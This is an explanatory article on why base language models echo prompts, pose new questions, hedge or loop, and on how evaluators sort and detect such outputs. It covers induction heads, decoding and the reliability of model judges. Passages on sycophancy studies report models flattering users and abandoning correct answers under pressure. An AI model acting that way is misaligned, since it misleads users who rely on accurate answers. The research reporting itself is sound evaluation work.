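# Echoing and hedging in base language models

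## What a base model does with a question

A base language model, or base model, is a neural network trained only to predict how a text continues. Developers make chat assistants by training base models further on instructions paired with good responses, which yields instruction-tuned models. Researchers still put questions and requests to base models, often to find out which of an assistant's habits were present before this further training. The outputs can be hard to use because a base model may repeat the question, write more questions, or produce "I don't know" instead of answering.

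### Next-token prediction

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given any sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. Web pages typically make up a large part of that text, according to Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, with textbooks, academic papers, code and synthetic documents alongside. To generate text, a program takes the model's probabilities, picks one token, appends it to the prompt and repeats. The probability of a whole output y₁ … yₙ after a prompt x is therefore a product:

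P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a base model as having learned to predict what follows the opening of a document, such as a book, a news article, a piece of code or a forum conversation. "What is the capital of France?" is one such opening. The model produces an answer if documents that open this way tend to continue with one. Nothing in the prediction separately measures whether the continuation is true or whether it responds to the opening.

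The best-known illustration comes from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, an instruction-tuned version of the base model GPT-3. OpenAI attributes GPT-3's faults partly to its being trained to predict the next word of internet text rather than to perform the user's task. Given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences", InstructGPT began an explanation, while GPT-3 wrote more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. GPT-3's output is a reasonable continuation if the prompt is read as the first line of a list of essay prompts. OpenAI picked this single sample for contrast, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

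### One question, four outputs

A question about France could appear in many kinds of web page. *Organize the Web* (Wettig et al., 2025) sorts web pages into 24 formats so that developers can control the mix of text they train on. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) reuses the scheme and gives the full list, which includes FAQs, question-and-answer forums, comment sections, tutorials and interview transcripts. The next paragraphs match these formats to outputs, but the matches are inferred from what such pages look like, not measured.

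An answer is likely if the document is a FAQ, a quiz with its key, or a question-and-answer forum. The next word is then "Paris", or "The", followed by the rest of a sentence about Paris. Such documents usually continue with another question or reply, and the model's output tends to do the same. *Repetitive Response Issue with Mistral-7B-v0.1 Model on Single Query*, a user's report on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a base model that repeatedly answered a question about Australia's capital. In *A large amount of irrelevant information is generated*, posted on the code-hosting site GitHub, kennethxian (2023) complained that a model had correctly given the sum of 1 and 1 and then added unrelated text. A contributor to the project replied that its first public releases were just base models.

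A base model may continue a question about a capital city with more questions of the same kind, as a worksheet would, with the answers on another sheet or nowhere. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the parallel case of a request for a tiramisu recipe, which a model might continue with a request for a cake recipe. A stranger example appears in *Beginner question*, a post on the Hugging Face forum, where a user had asked the small base model Llama-3.2-1B "What is the capital of Germany?". The model produced a multiple-choice quiz with the options Columbus, Atlanta, New York and Denver, and gave A as the answer. The user thought the model ought to know about Berlin. The quiz is poor evidence of whether it does, and the model may well assign Berlin a high probability in some other setting.

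Repeating the question is a plausible continuation if the text comes from a web page that shows its title in both the browser tab and the headline, a FAQ that lists all its questions before answering them, or a forum reply that quotes the opening post. Language models also contain induction heads, components that promote copying by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and raising the probability of the token that followed it. Some software returns the prompt joined to the continuation, so the output begins with the question even if the model didn't copy it. This is probably what happened to the user with the German quiz, who also asked why the output began with the question.

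People write "I'm not sure" in conversational text, such as chat logs, interviews and dialogue in novels, because a person in a conversation has to say something even without knowing the answer. Nobody writes it on a FAQ page. In a blog post also titled *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt gives "I don't know" as an example of the highly likely strings that base models generate instead of a response. His prompts marked user and assistant turns, so they already looked like conversation.

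### What instruction tuning adds

In instruction tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, but the training text is different. Each training item consists of an instruction and a response that fulfils it. Developers put the two into a template, which is the fixed text placed around a question. A template can be as plain as "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it. Chat templates use special markers to show where the user's and the assistant's turns begin.

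Chan and colleagues point out two details of this training. First, developers do not expect the chat markers to appear in the pretraining text, so in all the training data, the text after the assistant's marker has been a successful response. Second, the training counts prediction errors only on the response, so the model is not trained to predict instructions. Together, these details teach the model a response role, in which it recognizes where a response belongs and tends to answer there.

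During tuning, the model also learns where to stop. Responses in the tuning data finish with an end-of-sequence token, which ends generation. Base models have this token too, but in pretraining it typically marks the end of a whole document, and few documents end right after their first answer. After tuning, the model can output "Paris." and stop.

Hewitt and colleagues found evidence that base models already match responses to instructions about as well as their instruction-tuned versions do. They measured how often a model gives the right response to an instruction a higher probability than it gives a good response to a different, randomly chosen instruction. The base model Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time, and its instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. However, text that is not a response at all can be more probable than either candidate.

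They then trained Llama-2-7B on 1,030 responses with the instructions deleted. A language model acting as judge preferred the result to the ordinary instruction-tuned version 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untouched base model won only 2.4% of the time, but a handwritten program that applied three rules to its probabilities raised that to 24.4%. The program made the end-of-sequence token more likely as the output grew longer, penalized any token already used, and shifted 15 particular tokens up or down. Those 15 included the angle bracket that opens the role markers, which base models tend to repeat, and the word "I", which they used to begin mistaken refusals. Without the end-of-sequence rule, the win rate was only 10.4%.

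That is still well short of 43%, let alone 50%, and these are small models by current standards. The makers of Llama-2 have not ruled out instruction data in its pretraining, so the experiments with training (though not the one with rules) also covered OLMo-7B, whose developers did not intentionally include such data. The version of OLMo-7B trained only on responses won 43.7% of the time. The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a base model fails to answer because it cannot tell what an answer would be, since in many cases another continuation was more probable.

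### Prompts, decoding and the word "default"

Someone running a base model can get part of the same effect without training by choosing a better opening for the document. "Q: What is the capital of France? A:" looks much less like a line from a worksheet than the bare question does. A few-shot prompt goes further by first showing several solved examples, such as Italy with Rome and Spain with Madrid, so that an answer in the same form is the obvious continuation. Marks and colleagues describe how Askell and colleagues turned a base model into a rudimentary assistant in 2021 by placing fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. Such a model is still predicting a document. Chan and colleagues warn that the examples can also mislead, because a model may pick up only their format or the proportion of each label among them.

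In activation steering, the experimenter adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it runs, to push its output towards some trait. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) did this for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. At their strongest setting, the fully trained SmolLM3's average sycophancy score over 20 prompts rose from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100, while OLMo 3's hardly changed.

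The output also depends on how the program picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. The program can instead draw a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a number called the temperature, T. Each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T), so lowering the temperature makes the most probable token more likely to be picked. A temperature of 0 by convention means greedy decoding.

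The decoding method can change how often the same model answers or hedges. Suppose that after the bare question about France, a model has a 40% chance of starting another question, 30% of answering, 20% of copying the question and 10% of saying "I'm not sure", and that a single draw decides which it does. Greedy decoding then always produces another question, so the answering rate (the share of outputs that attempt the task) is zero. Sampling at temperature 1 gives an answering rate of 30%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the hedge from 10% of outputs to about 3%.

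A base model's "default" behaviour can only mean its likely output under a given prompt and decoding setting, not a fixed trait of the model. The claim that "base models echo by default" is therefore incomplete without a description of the prompt.

### The problem for an evaluator

A base model can continue a question with more questions, as if it were writing a worksheet. Such an output contains no false claims, sycophantic agreement or harmful instructions. If an evaluator testing for those behaviors counts it as a pass, a model that seldom addresses the question will look honest, independent and safe. On a knowledge test, the same output counts as a wrong answer and makes the model look ignorant.

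Chan and colleagues call this the instruction-following confound. They point out that textbooks contain wrong answers on purpose, so a base model might continue a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is incorrect. A scoring program that reads only the first letter would record C as the model's answer. They also tested 13 base models on 7,600 pairs of prompts, using greedy decoding. One prompt in each pair had a conclusion that followed logically, such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore". The other did not, such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore". For most prompts of both kinds, most of the models took the name that had appeared only once and copied the words that had followed it. This gives a valid conclusion in the first case ("Sam made dinner") and a fallacy in the second ("Ann had lunch"). But the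 prompts never asked for a valid conclusion, so the experiment shows what these models write after "therefore", not what they would write with a better prompt. Chan and colleagues do accept that benchmark scores of base models are useful for tracking a model under development.

With a tight prompt, the worry about multiple choice is small. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave four base models and their tuned descendants lettered options, an instruction to answer with a single letter, and the word "Answer:" to continue from. The models named a letter and then argued against it in at most 0.2% of single-turn outputs. Nearly every model wrote its most probable letter at least 98.5% of the time. The main exception was the Mistral base model, which wrote no letter in up to a tenth of cases on the datasets with four options.

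Free-form outputs are messier. In one of their sycophancy tests, Yang and colleagues had to discard outputs in which the model made up its own questions, a fault they found particularly common in base models. In another, which scores open-ended personal advice, the base models looked the least sycophantic of all the training stages, but some of the responses were malformed. After the researchers removed the incoherent ones, the three base models still scored 41% to 53%, against 75% to 84% after instruction tuning, so broken outputs did not account for the whole gap. On the first test, however, base models gave up a correct answer under pressure more often than their instruction-tuned versions did.

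Results in the wider literature also conflict. Yao and colleagues cite one study in which small base models abandon their answers about half the time when challenged, and another which concludes that base models barely give way. They attribute part of the disagreement to how researchers measure sycophancy. Studies that test base models in conversation also use different methods. Some use chat templates, some have a judge grade free-form answers, and some introduce a new argument at every turn.

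## Sorting a base model's raw outputs

Before computing any score, an evaluator should read a random sample of the model's raw outputs and sort them by hand. A hundred outputs for each prompt format is a reasonable start. If some kind of output makes up 3% of the total, a sample of 100 will contain at least one example about 95% of the time, because 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. But the sample gives only a rough estimate of how common each kind is. If 10 of the 100 outputs are echoes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

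Along with the text, it helps to save where the prompt ends, since some software joins the prompt and continuation, and whether the model stopped by itself or reached the length limit. The sorting has to be redone for each new template, because the template can change how often the model answers.

### The categories

The table gives an invented example of each kind of output for the prompt "What is the capital of France, and which river runs through it?" The last column shows which outputs count towards the answering rate.

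| Category | Example | Attempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Paris, and the Seine runs through it. | Yes |
| Full echo | What is the capital of France, and which river runs through it? | No |
| Partial echo | What is the capital of France, and which river runs past the hotel? | No |
| Continuation | Name two other cities on the same river. | No |
| Hedge without an answer | I'm not sure. | No |
| Hedge with an answer | I think it's Paris, on the Seine. | Yes |
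| Refusal | Sorry, I can't answer questions about geography. | No |
| Repetition loop | The river is the river is the river is the river | No |
| Unrelated text | Posted in News. Leave a comment. | No |

Empty outputs need their own label. Hedges are hard to tell from refusals, especially incompetent refusals such as "Sorry, I don't understand the question", so whoever sorts the outputs should write down how to distinguish the two before starting.

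Many outputs fit several rows. A base model may write "Paris, on the Seine", add five more questions, and then repeat the fifth until it hits the length limit. The safest approach is to look for an attempt first and give the other labels only to outputs that contain none. *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about topology, follows this order. It counts an output as an instruction-following error only if a fallback program also fails to find a valid answer in the text. These errors include outputs that name several candidates without choosing one, so "Paris or Lyon" would count as no answer.

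*Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) uses a different order to sort errors on a knowledge test. Simple rules first pick out incoherent text and loops, and a language model then separates errors of knowledge from errors of reasoning. Each response is assigned to the first category it matches. This is convenient for outputs already known to be wrong, but on a raw sample it would classify the Paris example as a loop and miss the correct answer in it.

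### The Turking Test

*The Turking Test* (Efrat and Levy, 2020) gives an early count of such outputs. Efrat and Levy gave written instructions to GPT-2, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, and checked whether it followed them. The title refers to "turkers", who do small paid tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk.

Three of the seven tasks were ones crowdworkers had done to build well-known datasets. For SNLI, the model had to write three sentences about a photo caption: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. For SQuAD, it had to write questions about a Wikipedia paragraph, and for NewsQA, questions about the highlights of a news story. In two simpler tasks, it had to list the nouns in a sentence, either all of them or only those that met a condition, such as plural nouns starting with a vowel. In the last two, it had to give the nth word or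 the nth character of a sentence.

Efrat and Levy scored GPT-2 leniently. They tried different wordings of each instruction on a small subset and kept the one that worked best. They ran both greedy decoding and nucleus sampling, which here drew only from the most probable tokens that together held 90% of the probability, and reported whichever did better. They allowed an introduction such as "Here are the nouns of the sentence:". They also accepted any output that began with a valid answer, because GPT-2 rarely produced the end-of-sequence token and tended to add irrelevant text after the answer.

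GPT-2 still did badly. On the four simpler tasks, many of its outputs consisted of copies of the source sentence or of the whole instruction:

| Task | Correct | Repeats the sentence or the input |
|---|---|---|
| List all nouns | 9.0% | 10% |
| List nouns that meet a condition | 3.5% | 30% |
| Write the nth word | 2.0% | 46% |
| Write the nth character | 1.3% | 59% |

Always writing "the" would have scored 6.4% on the nth-word task, and always writing "e" would have scored 13.8% on the nth-character task. Every output that consisted of repetition was wrong. These figures all come from greedy decoding. Nucleus sampling can reduce repetition, but it got none of the noun lists right.

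On the noun tasks, the model sometimes wrote several copies in a row. Such an output starts as an echo and becomes a repetition loop, but "echo" is the more informative label because the first copy came from the prompt. The kind of copying also varied with small changes in wording. Efrat and Levy examined 50 repetitive outputs from each of the nth-character and nth-word tasks, whose instructions are nearly identical. They found that 96% of the nth-character outputs began with the source sentence, while none of the nth-word outputs did.

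GPT-2 more often wrote a continuation on the three dataset-writing tasks. Efrat and Levy read 150 outputs from each task. GPT-2 extended the source text, for instance by adding more news highlights, in 24% of the NewsQA outputs and 17% of the SNLI outputs, but in only 3% of the SQuAD outputs, where the source was a full paragraph. It wrote more instructions in 19% of the SNLI outputs. The instructions for SNLI and NewsQA included a worked example, and 11% of the SNLI outputs and 6% of the NewsQA outputs drew on that example instead of the new text, sometimes copying it word for word.

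In 38% of the SQuAD outputs, GPT-2 wrote questions, but all of them were either unrelated to the paragraph or general enough to suit any paragraph ("Was the passage organized or extensive?"). These outputs count as attempts at the task. Only 0.2% of the SQuAD outputs were correct, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished bad questions from no questions.

### More recent base models

GPT-2 dates from 2019, so its echo rates should not stand in for those of current models. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) gives sample outputs from the base versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. In samples labelled "completion traps", the models continue the prompt as a document. The paper also shows empty outputs after the symbols that end a block of code. The samples fit the complaint of Yang and colleagues that base models made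 up their own questions, but they don't show how often any of this happens.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how average next-token uncertainty varies with output length. In base models, longer outputs often had lower average uncertainty, meaning that the text grew more predictable. After fine-tuning, this relation mostly shifted in the opposite direction. Repetition loops would produce the base-model pattern, but so would any other redundant text.

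### Detecting echoes

After sorting a sample by hand, an evaluator can write rules for the remaining outputs. For echoes, the strictest rule compares the start of the output with the start of the prompt. Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, used it in experiments on why small instruction-tuned models echo. Suppose the prompt has m tokens and the first k tokens of the output match the first k tokens of the prompt. Then:

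- full echo: k = m
- partial echo: 0.4m ≤ k < m

The rule is easy to compute and is designed to exclude answers that quote the prompt later on. Okulska and colleagues note that it also leaves out paraphrases and copies of later parts of the prompt.

The second omission matters for prompts like those in the Turking Test. The instruction there began "Write down the", but almost all the repetitive outputs examined for the nth-character task began with the source sentence, so the prefix rule would have counted almost none of them as echoes. Templates cause the same problem. If the prompt is "Q: What is the capital of France? A:" and the output is the question without the "Q:", the two texts differ from the first token. Comparing the output with the question alone, as well as with the whole prompt, fixes this. Ignoring capitalization and blank lines also helps, because under strict matching an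 extra line break at the start makes k zero.

On short prompts, the rule can make the opposite error and count a new question as a partial echo. "What is the capital of France?" is about seven tokens long. If the model continues with "What is the capital of Spain?", the first five tokens match, which is 71% of the prompt. Okulska and colleagues built one of their main prompt sets from texts of 24 to 192 tokens, where a chance match of 40% is much less likely. For a one-line question, it is better to count only full copies.

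A looser rule flags the output if the longest run of consecutive tokens that occurs anywhere in both the prompt and the output covers at least 40% of the prompt. Okulska and colleagues used a version of it to select prompts. The rule would catch most of the Turking Test echoes. The instruction "Write down the 5th letter from the sentence" has eight words, so any sentence of six or more words that follows it makes up over 40% of the prompt.

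But this rule also flags good answers. "The capital of France is Paris" shares a run of four of the question's seven tokens, or 57%, if the comparison ignores capital letters. The rule would also constantly flag answers to tasks that ask the model to quote or correct a passage. The longest shared run is therefore useful for choosing which outputs to read, but too unreliable to label them on its own.

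### Restated questions and stray text

Some models restate the question and then answer it. This is common in reasoning models, which have had further training to write out their working before a final answer. *Echoes as Anchors* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports restatements at the start of the working on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, in 78% of cases for Qwen3-8B, 71% for DeepSeek-8B and 86% for gpt-oss. A typical opening is "Okay, let me see. The problem is asking for", followed by a paraphrase.

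Rules that match text miss paraphrases, so Hao and colleagues trained a small classifier on numerical representations of the question and the first 32 words of the working. GPT-4.1 supplied the labels, and a manual check of 200 found over 96% agreement. On held-out examples, the classifier agreed with the labels 91.2% of the time. It found 90.8% of the restatements, and 92.1% of the openings it flagged were restatements.

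Restating the question isn't a sign of failure in these models. One of them, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, solved 63.8% of the problems where it restated the question and 57.2% of the others. The two groups contained different problems, so the model may have done better on the first group only because those problems were easier.

Hao and colleagues tested cause and effect more directly in a second experiment. They cut failed solutions in half and let the model continue either directly or after the inserted words "now I need to look back at the question again:". The insertion raised the share of correct answers from 15.9% to 26.2% for the DeepSeek model and from 21.3% to 29.3% for Qwen3-8B. For the base version of Qwen3-8B, the share was 10.6% either way. They did not test a neutral phrase for comparison, so the benefit may not come from the question itself.

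If an evaluator counts every restatement as an echo, a reasoning model may appear to echo more than its base version. Whether a restatement is an echo depends on whether an answer follows it. The restated openings that Hao and colleagues removed from the DeepSeek model's working averaged about 220 tokens, so a 200-token limit could cut off many outputs before the answer. *MindTopo* has a separate label for outputs that reach the token limit before giving an answer.

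Base models often write stray text after the answer, so searching the whole output for the correct string can give false matches. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might write "Sydney. Q: Where does the Australian parliament meet? A: Canberra." The search finds "Canberra" and marks the output correct. Cutting the output at the first line break avoids this, but it loses the answer if the output opens with a blank line or an introduction. Cutting at the next "Q:" works only if the model follows the template.

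Efrat and Levy accepted any output with a valid opening. This rule handles stray text well when a person judges the outputs, but a program that applied it literally could reward an echo. For example, if the prompt asks for the first letter of "Today was a good day", a copy of the sentence begins with the right letter.

### Detecting hedges

The simplest hedge detector is a list of phrases such as "I don't know", "I'm not sure" and "I think". It misses hedges outside the list, such as "That's a tough one" or "Nobody has settled this". It also flags phrases that have nothing to do with the model's answer, such as "I don't know" spoken by a character in a continued dialogue. If the prompt tells the model to write "I don't know" when unsure, the detector also flags an echo of the prompt. Checking for echoes before hedges prevents that last error.

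A phrase list also cannot distinguish "I'm not sure" from "I'm not sure, but I think it's Paris". Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, had the same problem with a detector that combined keywords with a language model to find abstentions, replies in which a model declines to answer. The detector agreed with human labels on 84 of 100 replies. It found 30 of the 33 real abstentions (90.9%), but only 30 of the 43 replies it flagged were abstentions (69.8%). Most of the 13 false flags were hedged replies that still ended in a concrete answer. The detector's abstention rate was therefore 43%, compared with 33% from the human labels.

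Graders should record separately whether each output expresses uncertainty and whether it contains an answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction in its grading instructions. A hedged reply counts as correct if it fully includes the right answer and nothing false or contradictory. A wrong claim counts as incorrect even if it begins with "I think". Replies that offer no answer count as "not attempted".

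### How far to trust a model judge

A language model that reads and labels each output can handle paraphrase and context better than a phrase list can. Several research groups have compared such judges with people. In *Over-Searching*, GPT-4o-mini judged whether its own replies to unanswerable questions were abstentions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested how well a judge could tell whether AI agents had held back from a task they should not carry out. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) tested how well a judge could tell whether a model had complied with or refused a request.

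| Source | Agreement with human labels | Disagreements where only the judge found abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (keywords and model) | 84 of 100 | 13 of 16 |
| *Over-Searching* | 84 of 100 | 10 of 16 |
| *AgentAbstain* | 196 of 200 | 4 of 4 |
| *You Shouldn't Have Asked* | 95 of 100 | not given |

In 27 of the 36 disagreements in the first three rows, the detector found an abstention where people found none. Hedging rates from such judges are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

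Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is when one label is much more common than the others. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, people classed 77 of the 100 responses as non-compliant, so a judge that called everything a refusal could have agreed with them on up to 77. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The judge's kappa was 0.857, and the kappa for Li and colleagues' detector was 0.664.

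Clear instructions probably explain part of the high agreement in *AgentAbstain*. Its judge received a description of each type of scenario and of what did and did not count as abstaining. The researchers revised the instructions to cover a case that an earlier version had overlooked, in which the agent blocked the harmful step but completed the safe ones. The choice of model may matter less. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of unanswerable questions, found similar accuracy across three judges. The researchers chose Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model, which missed the fewest abstentions.

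A judge can also give different verdicts on the same reply. *Jagged Judges* (2026) measured this for nine frontier models. One task was to decide whether replies to political prompts hedged. The researchers repeated the request, added a random string to the instructions, and swapped the order of two opposing arguments. On average, at most 0.7% of the verdicts on hedging changed, compared with 7% to 12% of the verdicts on refusal for the same replies.

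Pushback had a far larger effect. After up to ten turns of scripted objections, the judges had reversed between 11% and 54% of their hedging verdicts, depending on the type of objection and the grading scale. When another model wrote the objections to fit the conversation, they reversed 64% on a yes/no scale and 72% on a five-point scale. About 88% of the reversals on the yes/no scale went from "not hedged" to "hedged", but most of those on the five-point scale went towards less hedging.

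An evaluator who asks for each label once and never argues with the judge can look mainly at the first result, which is encouraging but still weak evidence about base models. In *Jagged Judges*, hedging meant caveats and opposing arguments in political replies, which is very different from answering "I don't know" to a factual question. That task also had no correct labels, so a judge could have been stable and still wrong. Across all the judging tasks, the items on which the nine models disagreed at the start were the most likely to flip later. Running two or three judges and reading the outputs on which they differ is therefore an easy way to direct the manual checking.

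The hand-sorted sample can also correct the judge's overall rate. If the judge flags a share q of all outputs, finds a share r of the real hedges, and wrongly flags a share f of the other outputs, then the true share is approximately

(q − f) / (r − f)

Li and colleagues' detector has an r of 0.909 and an f of 13/67, or 0.194. If it flagged 30% of a new set of outputs, the corrected estimate would be about 15%. This estimate holds only if the detector's error rates are the same on the new outputs, so the hand-sorted sample has to come from the model and template being tested.

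## Why base models repeat their input

Text on the web repeats itself, so a language model that copies earlier text often predicts the next token correctly. During training, models develop internal components that do this copying, and each copied token makes the next copy more likely. Some researchers also argue that models repeat text when they have not learned enough to produce a better continuation.

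### Repetition in ordinary text

An article about a river mentions the river's name many times. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), Yan, Xu and colleagues measured this kind of repetition in a copy of English Wikipedia with over 5.7 billion tokens. They split the text into windows of 1,024 tokens and calculated how likely a token was to come next, given how often it had already appeared in the window. The more often it had appeared, the more likely it was to appear again, so learning this pattern helps a model predict Wikipedia text.

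An echo copies many tokens in the same order, so it also matters whether repeated tokens tend to be followed by the same token as before. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) defines two measures of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token. Reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as last time. In the text "Paris is warm. Ann says Paris is cold. Ann left.", three of the ten words are repeats ("Paris", "is" and "Ann"), so the frequency is 3/10, ignoring the full stops. Only "Paris" is followed by the same word both times, so the reliability is 1/3.

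Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, tested whether repetitive training text produces repetitive models. Their main measure, rep-2, is the share of two-token pairs in a text that duplicate another pair:

rep-2 = 1 − (number of different pairs) / (total number of pairs)

Rep-2 is the share of adjacent word pairs in a text that repeat an earlier pair. "The cat sat the cat sat" has five pairs, two of which are repeats, so its rep-2 is 40%. The researchers sorted the texts in each of five datasets by rep-2, divided each dataset into six parts of equal length, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Within each dataset, the models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text. Under greedy decoding, their output was more than ten times as repetitive as their training text.

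The repetitive parts may also have differed from the rest in other ways, such as subject or style. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on whole datasets, randomly hiding repeated phrases from the model's attention during training. The text was the same, but the model could no longer rely on the repeats to predict it. This greatly reduced repetition in the output, which is better evidence of causation than the correlation.

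Training data alone doesn't explain repetition loops. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *Learning to Break the Loop* that only 0.02% of sentences in Wikitext-103, a dataset of Wikipedia articles, repeat the sentence before them. Yet a model trained on those articles got stuck repeating one sentence under greedy decoding. It had learned from the ordinary, useful repetition in its training text, but it repeated itself much more than that text did.

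### How an induction head copies

These language models consist of layers, each containing components called attention heads. At every position in the text, a head gives each earlier position a weight and brings in information from the positions with high weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers can work together to copy a sequence. For example, if the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the two heads can make the model more likely to predict "sat" next, because "sat" followed "cat" earlier.

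1. A head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the token after it. The position of "sat" now also holds the information that the previous token was "cat".
2. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer looks for positions whose previous token was "cat". It finds "sat". This second head is the induction head.
3. The induction head copies "sat" to the current position, which raises the probability that "sat" comes next.

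If the program then picks "sat", the same steps raise the probability of "on", then "the", and so on. In general, after "A B … A", the heads raise the probability of B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers. At first, the position of "sat" holds nothing that matches the second "cat", so an earlier layer has to add the information that "cat" came just before "sat".

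Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice. A head qualifies if, in the repeated sequence, it attends to the token that followed the current token the first time and raises that token's probability. Because this works on random tokens, induction heads don't need a stored list of familiar word pairs, and a model can echo a prompt that never appeared in its training data.

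Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models over the course of training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed early, at the same time as the model got sharply better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced this ability. For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most of this ability is mainly correlational.

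That claim goes well beyond literal copying, for which induction heads are a well-established mechanism. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) tested these heads in Llama-3-8B on pattern-completion tasks. Blocking the "A B … A" attention pattern in 1% of the induction heads reduced performance about as much as removing those heads completely.

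### Why a copy tends to continue

When a model has copied only "What" from the prompt, many continuations are still plausible, including a new question. Once it has copied "What is the capital of", it is much more likely to copy the rest of the question. Induction heads can also match several recent tokens at once, so a longer match can give a stronger signal.

The invented probabilities below show the effect for "What is the capital of France?". The last column multiplies the probabilities up to that point.

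| Token | Probability of copying it next | Probability of copying everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| What | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| is | 0.55 | 0.165 |
| the | 0.70 | 0.116 |
| capital | 0.85 | 0.098 |
| of | 0.90 | 0.088 |
| France | 0.95 | 0.084 |
| ? | 0.95 | 0.080 |

Sampling at temperature 1 would produce a full echo 8% of the time. If the probability of copying each token had stayed at 0.30, the figure would be 0.02%. Most attempts that fail do so at one of the first two tokens. Once the model has copied "What is the", it has a 69% chance of copying the rest.

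Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the first token determines whether the model copies the question. If "What" is the most probable opening, the model copies the whole question every time, because each later token in the copy has a probability above one half. If another opening is more probable, with a probability of 0.31 for example, the model never produces this echo.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of repetition in a model with 750 million parameters. They gave it a sentence repeated 100 times and recorded how probable each token was in each copy. Over 90% of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first, even when the sentence consisted of random tokens. The probabilities then rose almost steadily until they levelled off.

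They also rose faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with. Greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences, which helps explain why it often ends in loops.

Yan and colleagues found the same effect in larger base models. In LLaMA-7B, repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten repeats also made a sentence much more probable in all the other OPT and LLaMA models they tested, which ranged from 125 million to 65 billion parameters.

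In a further test on the LLaMA models, Yan and colleagues kept only two tokens of each sentence fixed and replaced the others with new random ones at every repeat. Several repeats raised the probability of the second fixed token from about 0 to 0.4 if the two were next to each other, and to about 0.2 if other tokens separated them. This effect is also part of why few-shot prompts work, since tokens such as "Answer:" recur in every example.

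The effect was stronger in larger models, yet larger models generally write less repetitive text. Li and colleagues compared OPT models and found that repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, though the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot. Larger models may start fewer loops because they more often have a better continuation, even though they copy more strongly once a loop begins.

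The effect of repetition on a word's probability depends on where the word would appear next. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, repeated a word up to 30 times and measured its probability at two places. Directly after the repeats, the probability rose and then levelled off in the three models tested there. One clause later, inside a new sentence, it typically rose at first and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, the average probability at the later position peaked at 0.22 after 3 repeats and was 0.07 after 30. The average word's probability fell at least somewhat from its peak in all 13 models tested, most of them base models. Self-reinforcement is therefore strongest when the model directly continues the repeated text, as in a loop or an echo.

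### Okulska and colleagues' experiments on echoes

The experiments on self-reinforcement mostly put repeated text into the prompt. In an echo, the prompt usually contains the text only once, and the model produces the second copy itself. Okulska and colleagues studied this case in six small instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, OLMo and SmolLM families. They built three sets of prompts:

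- **Set A (384 prompts).** Each of the six models wrote short texts, such as explanations, code and problem statements. The researchers gave each text back to the model that wrote it and sampled ten outputs. They kept the text if at least one output contained an unbroken stretch of at least 40% of it.
- **Set B (384 prompts).** Each model answered a short request, then received its own answer as a new prompt, with no record of the earlier exchange. After ten rounds, the researchers kept the last answer. Many of these prompts read like something an assistant would say to a user, and contain no request.
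- **Set C (128 prompts).** The researchers produced these in the same way as set A, but kept only texts that the model did not echo during screening.

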